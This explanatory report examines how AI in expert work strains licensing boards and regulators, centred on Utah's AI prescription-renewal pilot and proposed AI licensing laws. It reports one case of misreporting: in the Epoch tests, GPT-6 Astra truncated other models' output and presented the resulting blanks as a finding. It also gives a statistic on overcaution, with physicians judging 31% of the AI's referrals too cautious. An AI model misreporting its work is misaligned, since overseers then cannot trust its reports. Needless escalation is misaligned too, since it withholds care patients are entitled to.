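# How rapid AI gains in expert work strain regulators, professional bodies and public trust

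## Licences, regulators and why people trust experts

In most countries a person needs official permission to practise medicine or law, and in many places to fill teeth, sell houses or cut hair. Boards issue licences, professional associations write ethics rules, courts hear negligence claims, and government agencies approve drugs and devices. Scientific journals do a similar job without licences by having researchers check one another's papers. These institutions developed to oversee human experts, who take years to train and can produce only a limited amount of work. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems took on more of this work, including renewing prescriptions, drafting lawsuits, finding software flaws and proving theorems. The institutions must now deal with a new kind of practitioner and, in several fields, more work to check.

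### Why governments regulate expert work

A person who hires an expert usually cannot tell good work from bad. The economist Kenneth Arrow based his 1963 analysis of medical care on this problem, and much of the later argument for regulation follows it. People fall ill irregularly, so they get little practice at buying treatment, and they cannot test an operation before they have it. *Contemporary specificities of labour in the health care sector*, a discussion of Arrow's argument, quotes the conclusion that there is "an element of trust in the relation". The outcome is also weak evidence of quality, since some patients recover after poor care and others die after excellent care. Arrow expected other institutions to emerge where the market failed in this way. Turunen (2026), in *From Arrow to evidence*, applies the same reasoning to workplace health services in the Nordic countries, where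 workers often cannot observe or interpret the risks of their own jobs.

Exams, licences, liability and discipline fill this gap at different moments, so the client never has to assess the work. An exam tests candidates before they meet any client. The licence sets a scope of practice, the acts its holder may perform, and anyone else who performs them commits unauthorised practice. If a client comes to harm, a court compares the work with the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a reasonable professional in the same situation. Discipline can end a career. A patient who trusts an unfamiliar doctor is relying largely on the people who examined that doctor years earlier and on others who could take the licence away.

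Arrow's argument has critics even within health economics. *Why the Economic Aspects of Healthcare are not Unique* points out that clients also know less than the seller in legal advice and car repair, that doctors lack information too, and that a patient with a chronic condition may come to know more about it than the doctor. The case for a licence weakens if clients can judge for themselves. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis may weaken it further, although the patient then has to judge whether the chatbot is reliable.

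### The case against licensing

A second group of economists explains the same rules by the interests of the people who hold the licences. In a chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman described the spread of licensing as a step back towards the medieval guilds. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022), his main argument is that worries about quality justify certification at best. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but only people who have passed the test may call themselves certified, and customers choose whom to hire. The same account says licences survive because each one costs a consumer too little to be worth fighting, while the roofers or welders who hold it will fight hard to keep it. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an older chapter that used Illinois figures from 1958, noted, on evidence it called "informal", that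 complaints about unlicensed practitioners did not come from consumers.

In 2006, the economist Morris Kleiner estimated that licensing cost American consumers between $116 billion and $139 billion a year. Kleiner based the estimate on the extra pay that licence holders earn, so it measures money that moves from customers to practitioners. Some of that money may pay for better work, but the estimate does not measure how much. Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that 29% of US workers held a licence in 2008.

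The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth examined the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards in the United States in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017). She found that 1,515 of them, or 85%, must by law have a majority of members who hold a current licence in a profession the board regulates. Practitioners had even more control in practice, because seats for outsiders stood empty and some boards did not let outsiders vote. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case involving North Carolina's dental board, that a board controlled by active practitioners can face antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises it. A board of practising doctors that tried to shut out an AI competitor could face the same risk.

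Allensworth then spent hundreds of hours in board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people for a book, *The Licensing Racket*. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* summarises the findings. Boards raised barriers to entry over time. Cosmetology boards, for instance, extended their authority to African-style hair braiding as it grew popular. Yet the same boards were lenient with existing licence holders and often protected dangerous practitioners' careers. Doctors who kept their licences after a disciplinary hearing tended to end up treating the uninsured, the poor and prisoners, because better hospitals would not hire them.

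That second finding complicates both accounts. If boards mostly let bad doctors continue, patients are getting less protection than Arrow's argument implies, but the remedy may be more supervision, not less. Allensworth would keep licensing where it "makes sense", which she says is "when a job is dangerous and requires professional judgement". That includes medicine but not hair braiding. She would give boards more money and more outside members, or have state governments take over their decisions.

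### Who does what

A licensing board is a public body that decides who may practise a profession and disciplines those who do it badly. In the United States, state legislatures typically pass a practice act for a profession and create a board to apply it. The average state has 39 boards, and Allensworth found that 78% of them have explicit power to write rules.

A professional body is an association that speaks for a profession and often sets its exams, ethics rules or training standards. It usually cannot take away a licence. A host who works for the American Bar Association explained on a Legal Talk Network podcast that the association gets requests to disbar lawyers and has to turn them down. Lawyers are a special case, since state courts oversee them more than legislatures do. Professional bodies and licensing boards are less separate than their formal roles suggest, because most board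 members come from the associations.

Regulatory agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employ permanent staff and mostly deal with products. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug or a medical device, and generally leaves states to regulate the practice of medicine. Software that makes medical decisions fits this division badly because it is a product that does things the law reserves for people with a licence.

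### How AI compared with professionals in late 2026

By November 2026 mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in a form that a computer can check. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) adds that this standard leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

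Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from areas such as graphic design and research planning. The models received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count 65% as a failure because a manager would send the work back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped other models' output at so short a length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those blanks as a finding about the models.

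In November Epoch tested six newer models, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities, and none met its staff standard on any task, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (2026). The standard was high, and the work came from one small research organisation rather than a clinic or a law firm. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. The tasks that models fail are therefore, to some extent, the ones that remain after an employer has handed the rest to AI.

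*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tests whether a model that can do an easy task does it every time. It uses 544 questions that need no expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers used the six answers to calculate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

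Some drop was bound to happen. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better because their errors cluster. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

The study does not show that people are steadier, because the researchers did not give the human raters the same question four times. Individual raters, working without tools, scored 90.8% on the original question in each family. That was below the best models, even after the researchers removed any question that fewer than three of four raters solved. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

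### Why regulators look at the worst cases

A licence covers every case its holder will take on, and no board will ever review most of them. Each client is affected by how the professional handles their own case, not by the professional's average performance. A surgeon's good work on Monday does not help a patient harmed on Tuesday. Licensing exams therefore set a minimum standard, and disciplinary hearings focus on the worst thing a professional did.

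A single weakness in software can cause the same mistake across a whole country. A system that handles a million cases with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes. Thousands of doctors with the same error rate would together make as many, but their mistakes would vary, and a board could deal with the doctors one at a time. Copies of one model share the same faults, and models from different companies share some faults too. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial puzzle, although they had little trouble with the other three. Using a second model to check the first may therefore catch fewer mistakes than one would hope.

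Exams designed around human weaknesses can also miss the places where a model fails. An examiner asks a small sample of questions and takes good answers as evidence about everything else, because long experience has shown which human abilities tend to go together. Models have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. Across 19 types of question in *Humanity's First Exam*, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and the models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy.

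Average performance still matters, though. If the alternative to an imperfect system is a doctor who errs more often, or no doctor at all, refusing the system harms people too. Patients harmed this way never appear at a disciplinary hearing, which gives regulators a reason to be more cautious than the system's average performance justifies.

### Rules that arrive too early or too late

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) dates when three kinds of AI came into wide use at work: chatbots in March 2023, models that reason through a problem before answering in January 2025, and agents that carry out long tasks on their own in January 2026. The intervals were 22 and 12 months. A legislature that meets once a year has one or two chances to amend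 a practice act in each interval, and the licensing board must then write its rules.

Evidence also goes out of date. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions in late July 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR report that the abilities they track are also getting harder to measure. Work has changed more slowly than the models have. Dominski and colleagues found that overall employment in the occupations most exposed to AI did not fall in the three years to mid-2026, though the number of workers under 30 did.

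Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology's effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are plain, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is hard. A medical board faces this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, when it regulates an AI system. The board cannot know how the system will fail before patients use it, but once clinics have reorganised around it, withdrawing it would hurt patients.

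Small supervised trials, such as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, are meant to provide evidence while changes are still easy to make. They are more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. To be 95% confident that a serious error happens less than once in 1,000 cases, a regulator needs about 3,000 independent cases with no such error.

### How a little more work becomes a long wait

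AI can also strain an institution by sending it more to check, as the rise in court filings suggests. What counts then is verification capacity, the amount of submitted work an institution can properly check in a given time. Suppose a body can check μ cases a week on average and receives λ. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a case spends in the system, including the check itself, is

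W = 1/(μ − λ), as long as λ is smaller than μ.

The formula follows from a balance. In the long run the queue must grow from n cases to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 back to n. If pₙ is the share of time with n cases in the system, then λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁. The average number of cases works out at λ/(μ − λ), and dividing by the arrival rate λ gives W. For a body that can check 100 cases a week:

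| Arrivals per week | Average time in the system | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 weeks | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 weeks | 9 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | no stable average | grows by 10 a week |

A 10% rise in arrivals, from 90 to 99, makes the average time ten times as long. This happens because staff cannot save unused time from a quiet afternoon for a busy one, and near full capacity there are too few quiet hours to clear the cases that arrive in bunches. At 110 arrivals, the backlog passes 500 cases within a year and keeps growing.

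The model assumes that a single examiner takes cases from a single line. Cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and checking times vary at random around a fixed average, with many short checks and a few very long ones. The model also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that the rates hold long enough for the averages to settle, which would take years at 99 arrivals. Real institutions have several examiners, sort urgent cases from trivial ones, and can hire people or use AI to check faster. They can also check each case less carefully, which keeps the queue short and hides the strain.

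The same arithmetic makes it hard to assign blame for delays. At a body that receives 50 cases a week, nine more raise the average time per case from 0.02 weeks to about 0.024, a change nobody would notice. At a body that already receives 90, the same nine raise it from under a day to a week. Allensworth found boards short of resources for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. When AI adds to such a board's caseload, the delay has two causes, and either fewer cases or more staff would shorten it.

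## Utah's AI prescription renewals and its medical board

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a health company with a chatbot and a network of doctors, and it handles drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed clinicians, so the state waived part of the law for a trial. The Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it had begun, and in April it asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day.

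### The law that allowed the pilot

The Utah legislature passed SB 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in 2024. The act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce and gave it a regulatory sandbox, which waives some rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Zach Boyd, the office's director, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the law is unclear for some applicants and forbids what others want to do.

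The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot waive a rule alone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement. Each agreement covers one company and one product for at most 12 months at first, and the office can end it at any time.

Doctronic and the two state bodies signed their agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) took effect despite its title. In it, the division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's software when it renews a prescription, and not to discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. Patients kept the right to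 sue. The office now describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise about discipline.

### How a renewal works

A patient opens a free account and verifies their identity through an outside company. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

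Next the chatbot interviews the patient. It confirms how they take the drug and what it treats, then asks whether the drug is working and if they have noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician.

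The system passes a case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is too complex for its preset limits, or the drug may be causing a problem. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

Published counts of the eligible drugs range from about 190 to 192. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It still includes statins and the diabetes drug metformin, although the office notes in the same memorandum that liver tests matter for patients on statins and kidney tests for those on metformin.

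### When a doctor checks the decision

Under the original plan, a physician would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system would send renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians would review each one afterwards. From then on, they would check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Only in the second and third phases would Doctronic be autonomous clinical AI, software that makes a medical decision without a clinician approving each case first. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires a review of every case.)

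The office has since tightened the requirements for leaving the first phase. Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions within a medication group before that group can advance, and the office must still approve the move. The original drug list has at least nine classes, including heart drugs, blood thinners and mental health drugs. If the groups match those classes, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance.

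Doctronic must report, among other measures, the concordance rate, which is the share of cases in which the AI and the reviewing professional reach the same decision. The agreement sets no minimum rate, but the office requires at least 95% for a newer pilot in which an AI system treats acne.

### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals too cautious.

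The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If the 91% came from 250 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 94%, and a smaller sample would widen the range.

The percentages are easier to interpret as counts. For every 1,000 requests, they imply roughly this:

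| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI referred the case to a doctor | 87 | 193 |

The table is based on the assumption that a doctor who found a referral too cautious would have renewed the prescription. If so, doctors would have renewed about 742 of the 1,000, and a program that approved every request would have had 74% of its recommendations accepted. Doctronic's 91% is better than that, but by less than a reader might think from the 91% alone.

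The 65 cases in the top right matter most for safety, because in a later phase those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the share of recommendations approved but not lower it. Counting approval by either physician, that share rises from 91% to 97%. Neither physician approved the other 3%, or about 22 per 1,000 requests.

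The state reasonably replies that doctors also disagree with one another. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board, officials report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree among themselves. So some of the 9% is probably ordinary variation between doctors, and the independent review could establish how much.

Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now refers. The state says it is in no rush for that. A retuned system would need new testing, since the existing results come from the more cautious version.

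### What a few hundred cases can show

About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. How much harm that record leaves possible depends on the number of cases. Suppose a share p of renewals causes serious harm, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set

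(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 250 cases and no serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. With 1,000 cases, the limit falls to 0.3%. For a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year, those limits would correspond to 1,200 and 300 cases of serious harm. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but a sample of this size is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

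The first phase cannot support even the 1.2% limit for the AI acting alone, because a physician checked every renewal and could catch mistakes before they harmed anyone. A first phase without harm is therefore evidence about the AI and the physician together. Their disagreements are better evidence about the AI itself, and Doctronic rated the risk in the reported ones from none to "minor-to-moderate".

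Counting by medication group is an improvement because risk varies widely between drugs. The list includes vitamin D and allergy tablets as well as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. Under the original rule, apixaban could have entered the second phase on the strength of vitamin and allergy renewals, with hardly any apixaban cases among those counted.

If the system made five seriously wrong renewals in a month during the third phase and physicians checked a random 10% of all cases, they would have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵). With a 5% sample, the chance would be 23%.

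### Why agreement with doctors is not a patient outcome

A patient on a blood pressure drug might tell the AI they feel well even though their kidneys have begun to fail. If the pharmacy record shows regular refills, the AI could recommend renewal, and a physician reading the same interview and record could approve it. The case would count as agreement, although both decisions were wrong.

The office's memorandum shows how easily this could happen. Surescripts holds a record of what a patient has collected from pharmacies. A full medical record would add test results, blood pressure readings, hospital discharge notes and reasons for stopping a drug. The office concedes that such information matters most in the care of long-term conditions, which the pilot covers. Reviewers may also lean towards a recommendation they have already seen, a tendency called automation bias. Sometimes the physician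 is wrong, and the disagreement then counts unfairly against the AI.

Doctronic's pre-launch evidence has a similar limit. The company compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed over months or years.

To measure outcomes, the state would have to follow patients after the renewal and record missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. It would also have to compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, because people who choose a chatbot may be younger or healthier than other patients. When it launched the pilot, the state promised to track adherence, safety and costs (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Utah Department of Commerce,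 2026). At three months the office had no robust evidence of benefit, and it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### The board's objections and the state's reply

Eleven of the board's 14 members, eight physicians and three physician assistants, signed the letter of 20 April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. Members cited their decades of experience across specialties. The law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman reads the letter as a claim that the board is best placed to decide whether a refill meets the standard of care.

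Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of the licensing division, replied on 21 April in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of the changes they suggested. Boyd and Steinagel saw no reason to stop the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and, in a footnote, that it should make such recommendations in public meetings. They also invited it to review the pilot's data and future proposals.

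Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, described the exchange in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026): "And no, you don't have a say in it." The article describes the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. This is compatible with the state's account, since the clinicians it consulted gave advice but did not make the decision.

The state's main reply to the board works only for the first phase, when a physician approves every renewal and patients have roughly the protection the board wants. But the pilot is meant to test whether that approval is necessary, and the board's objection applies fully once physicians no longer approve every renewal.

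The state justifies the later phases by pointing to poor access to care. In its memorandum, it cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and says new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The office also cites about 125,000 US deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who cannot afford the drug.

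The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or give the patient a free video appointment. It decided that Doctronic only has to recommend these steps and record why a patient declines, because a strict rule could exclude people with no regular doctor. Those patients have the most to gain from an easy renewal, but a doctor is also least likely to notice if their condition worsens.

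The American College of Physicians (2026), a professional body with 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system can safely work unsupervised, and that the cases in which reviewers wanted more information are a reason to keep the reviewers. It wanted evaluators to look for missed problems, wrongful denials and unequal results between patient groups. The consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) went further and backed the board's call for suspension.

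Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law and a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group, was more favourable. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she wrote in March that the pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". She credited its early physician review and escalation rules. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her criticisms: little evidence preceded the launch, nobody had planned an independent evaluation or promised to publish the company's findings, and Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability.

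She also raised a drawback that no agreement rate would measure. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and they may find other health problems at those visits. Critics of licensing such as Friedman might add that doctors are paid for the visits. The visits may still help patients, and data on what happens to patients who skip them would help show how much.

### What has changed since April

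The state tightened the pilot but did not grant the suspension the board wanted. In its memorandum of 6 May, the office cited concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards and proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. The office also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about day 90. It told Doctronic to delete the clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to exempt renewal decisions from a damages cap that could be as low as $200.

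Several of these changes, along with the independent review and the published results, address criticisms Mello made in March. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with Boyd's office. The office has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and most applicants revise their proposals several times. This role has given the board more influence and added to its work.

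Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, now have agreements for refills. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that by early October Utah had also authorised AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. Nolla Health runs that pilot, and two independent physicians must approve each prescription at the start. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewals.

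In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists that end date in its FAQ but announces neither an extension nor a move to the second phase.

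## Whether a state should license AI to practise medicine

Utah waives its law for one product at a time to let AI renew prescriptions. A model bill circulating among state legislators would replace such waivers with a new kind of medical licence, held by the company whose software treats patients. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US doctors, instead proposes authorising an AI system to perform particular functions, and insists that this would not make it a physician. Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy. A patient harmed by AI could hold a different party responsible under each approach.

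### Licensing a company

The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It would require a licence for any company that offers "fully autonomous" AI. Such an AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances. Software that only provides information would need no licence.

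The institute published version 2.0 of the bill on 17 August and version 2.1 on 25 September. The August text contains all the main terms that the physician Azra Bihorac, in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), attributes to the later version. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

A company would start with a provisional licence for at least two years, unless it persuaded the director of the state's licensing division to convert it to a full licence sooner. To gain a full licence, it would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. Meanwhile, the director could confine the service to certain counties, cap its patient numbers or require doctors to confirm its decisions. The limits on place and numbers would not apply to a consenting patient if a physician attested,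 for example, that the patient had several chronic conditions or could not see a suitable clinician soon enough. Any requirement for doctors to confirm decisions would still apply.

The bill limits the effect of missing its 90-day deadline. If the director misses it, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements, but this licence lasts only 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first. Before the 90-day deadline starts to run, the director has 30 days to check that the application is complete. If the agency never replied, the company could start treating patients on day 120 and would have to stop on day 210. A review of research ethics could add 30 days. AI services are most likely to come into use before any official has examined the evidence for them if an understaffed agency receives a rush of applications.

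A general rule restricting AI providers would need a two-thirds vote, or six votes, from a new nine-member advisory board. The governor would appoint four licensed health workers, one member of the public, and four people with expertise in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety. The health workers and the public member together would be one vote short. None of the nine has to be a physician. The director would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and would have to choose the least restrictive remedy. These requirements apply to general rules, so the director could still suspend a single company without the board's approval.

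The Cicero Institute presents the two-thirds rule as protection against professions that guard their own market. That concern has some basis, since licence holders form the majority on most state licensing boards. The bill removes that majority, but it also stops every other licensing board from restricting the use of a licensed AI provider, so a medical board could not discipline a doctor merely for relying on one. In its summary, also titled *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the institute writes that the trial period lets "the Medical Board" verify safety data, but the bill gives that job to the division's director.

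### Authorising a function

The AMA has a policy page titled "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". A proposed AMA resolution (2026), which the association received in March, cited Cicero's bill and called for model legislation against independent licences for AI "providers".

The AMA's position is less absolute than that title suggests. In October it published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework's four questions cover which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. According to Bihorac, its central principle is that an AI must earn clinical authority with evidence and keep it by performing well. The AMA even uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines this as permission to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure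 to practice medicine".

A defined capacity needs precise limits. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy and apply them to one task and action at a time:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a human must approve in each case |
| A3 | Acts within set limits without approval of each case |
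| A4 | Manages care and adapts its approach |

On this scale, the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot is A2, and the later phases would be A3. The same product could be A3 for renewing a blood pressure drug and A1 for choosing a new one. Liu and Liu would record each permission and its conditions in an "automation scope of practice", and lower the level or suspend the action if the conditions were no longer met. They present this as a proposal and call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

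Cicero's bill also has levels of autonomy, and it limits a provider to uses for which the company has validated its AI. The same narrow task could therefore qualify under either approach. They differ more over the burden of proof. The bill presumes that AI services are lawful unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data, although companies would still have to meet the state's benchmarks. The AMA's principle puts the burden on whoever wants the AI to have more authority. This difference matters most for new uses, which have little evidence either way.

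State medical boards are moving towards the AMA's position. In December 2026 their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions, as Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*. Each board must decide whether to adopt the Federation's advice. In a state that passed Cicero's bill, a medical board could not enforce that advice against a licensed AI provider, because the bill gives the director exclusive authority.

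Consumer groups had asked the Federation for a stricter rule in July. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) asked that every diagnosis and prescription remain attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews" the patient's circumstances. The rule would exclude the later phases of Utah's pilot, in which doctors would review renewals only afterwards or in samples.

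### Reserving the decision for humans

Illinois put a similar principle into law for one field in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as preparing notes, which in some cases requires the client's consent. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts public self-help material that is not presented as therapy, so it is debatable whether the law covers general chatbots that people use as therapists.

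Other states have chosen narrower limits:

- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and Oregon forbids chatbots to use the title "nurse", according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025).
- Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment if they personally review its output before making a decision (JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*).
- California passed AB 1979 in September 2026. The July version required health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when they use AI advice, according to an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).
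- Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a licence, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a set of slides from an August conference on regulation.

The Texas rule keeps a doctor responsible for every decision but lets AI do much of the preparation. A title ban like Oregon's may stop patients from mistaking software for a nurse, but it does not limit the advice the software gives.

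### One misdiagnosis under each approach

Suppose a 24-year-old man tells an AI service that he has felt low for weeks. The AI diagnoses depression and recommends an antidepressant. He actually has bipolar disorder, but the AI didn't ask about past periods of high energy and little sleep, which would have suggested it. Antidepressants taken alone can trigger mania in some people with the disorder. He becomes manic, spends his savings, loses his job and ends up in hospital.

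| | Company licence | Authorised function | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can explain the error? | The company, from its records | The developer, the hospital and any doctor who reviewed the case | The clinician |
| Who can lose permission to practise? | The company | The AI system, for that function, and a doctor at fault | The clinician |
| Whom can the patient sue? | The company | Whoever could have prevented the harm | The clinician and possibly the employer |

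Under Cicero's bill, the company is the obvious defendant if the man sues. Once he reasonably relies on the service, a provider–patient relationship exists, and the company owes him the same standard of care as a human provider would. This is an advantage over a consumer app whose owner denies that it gives medical care.

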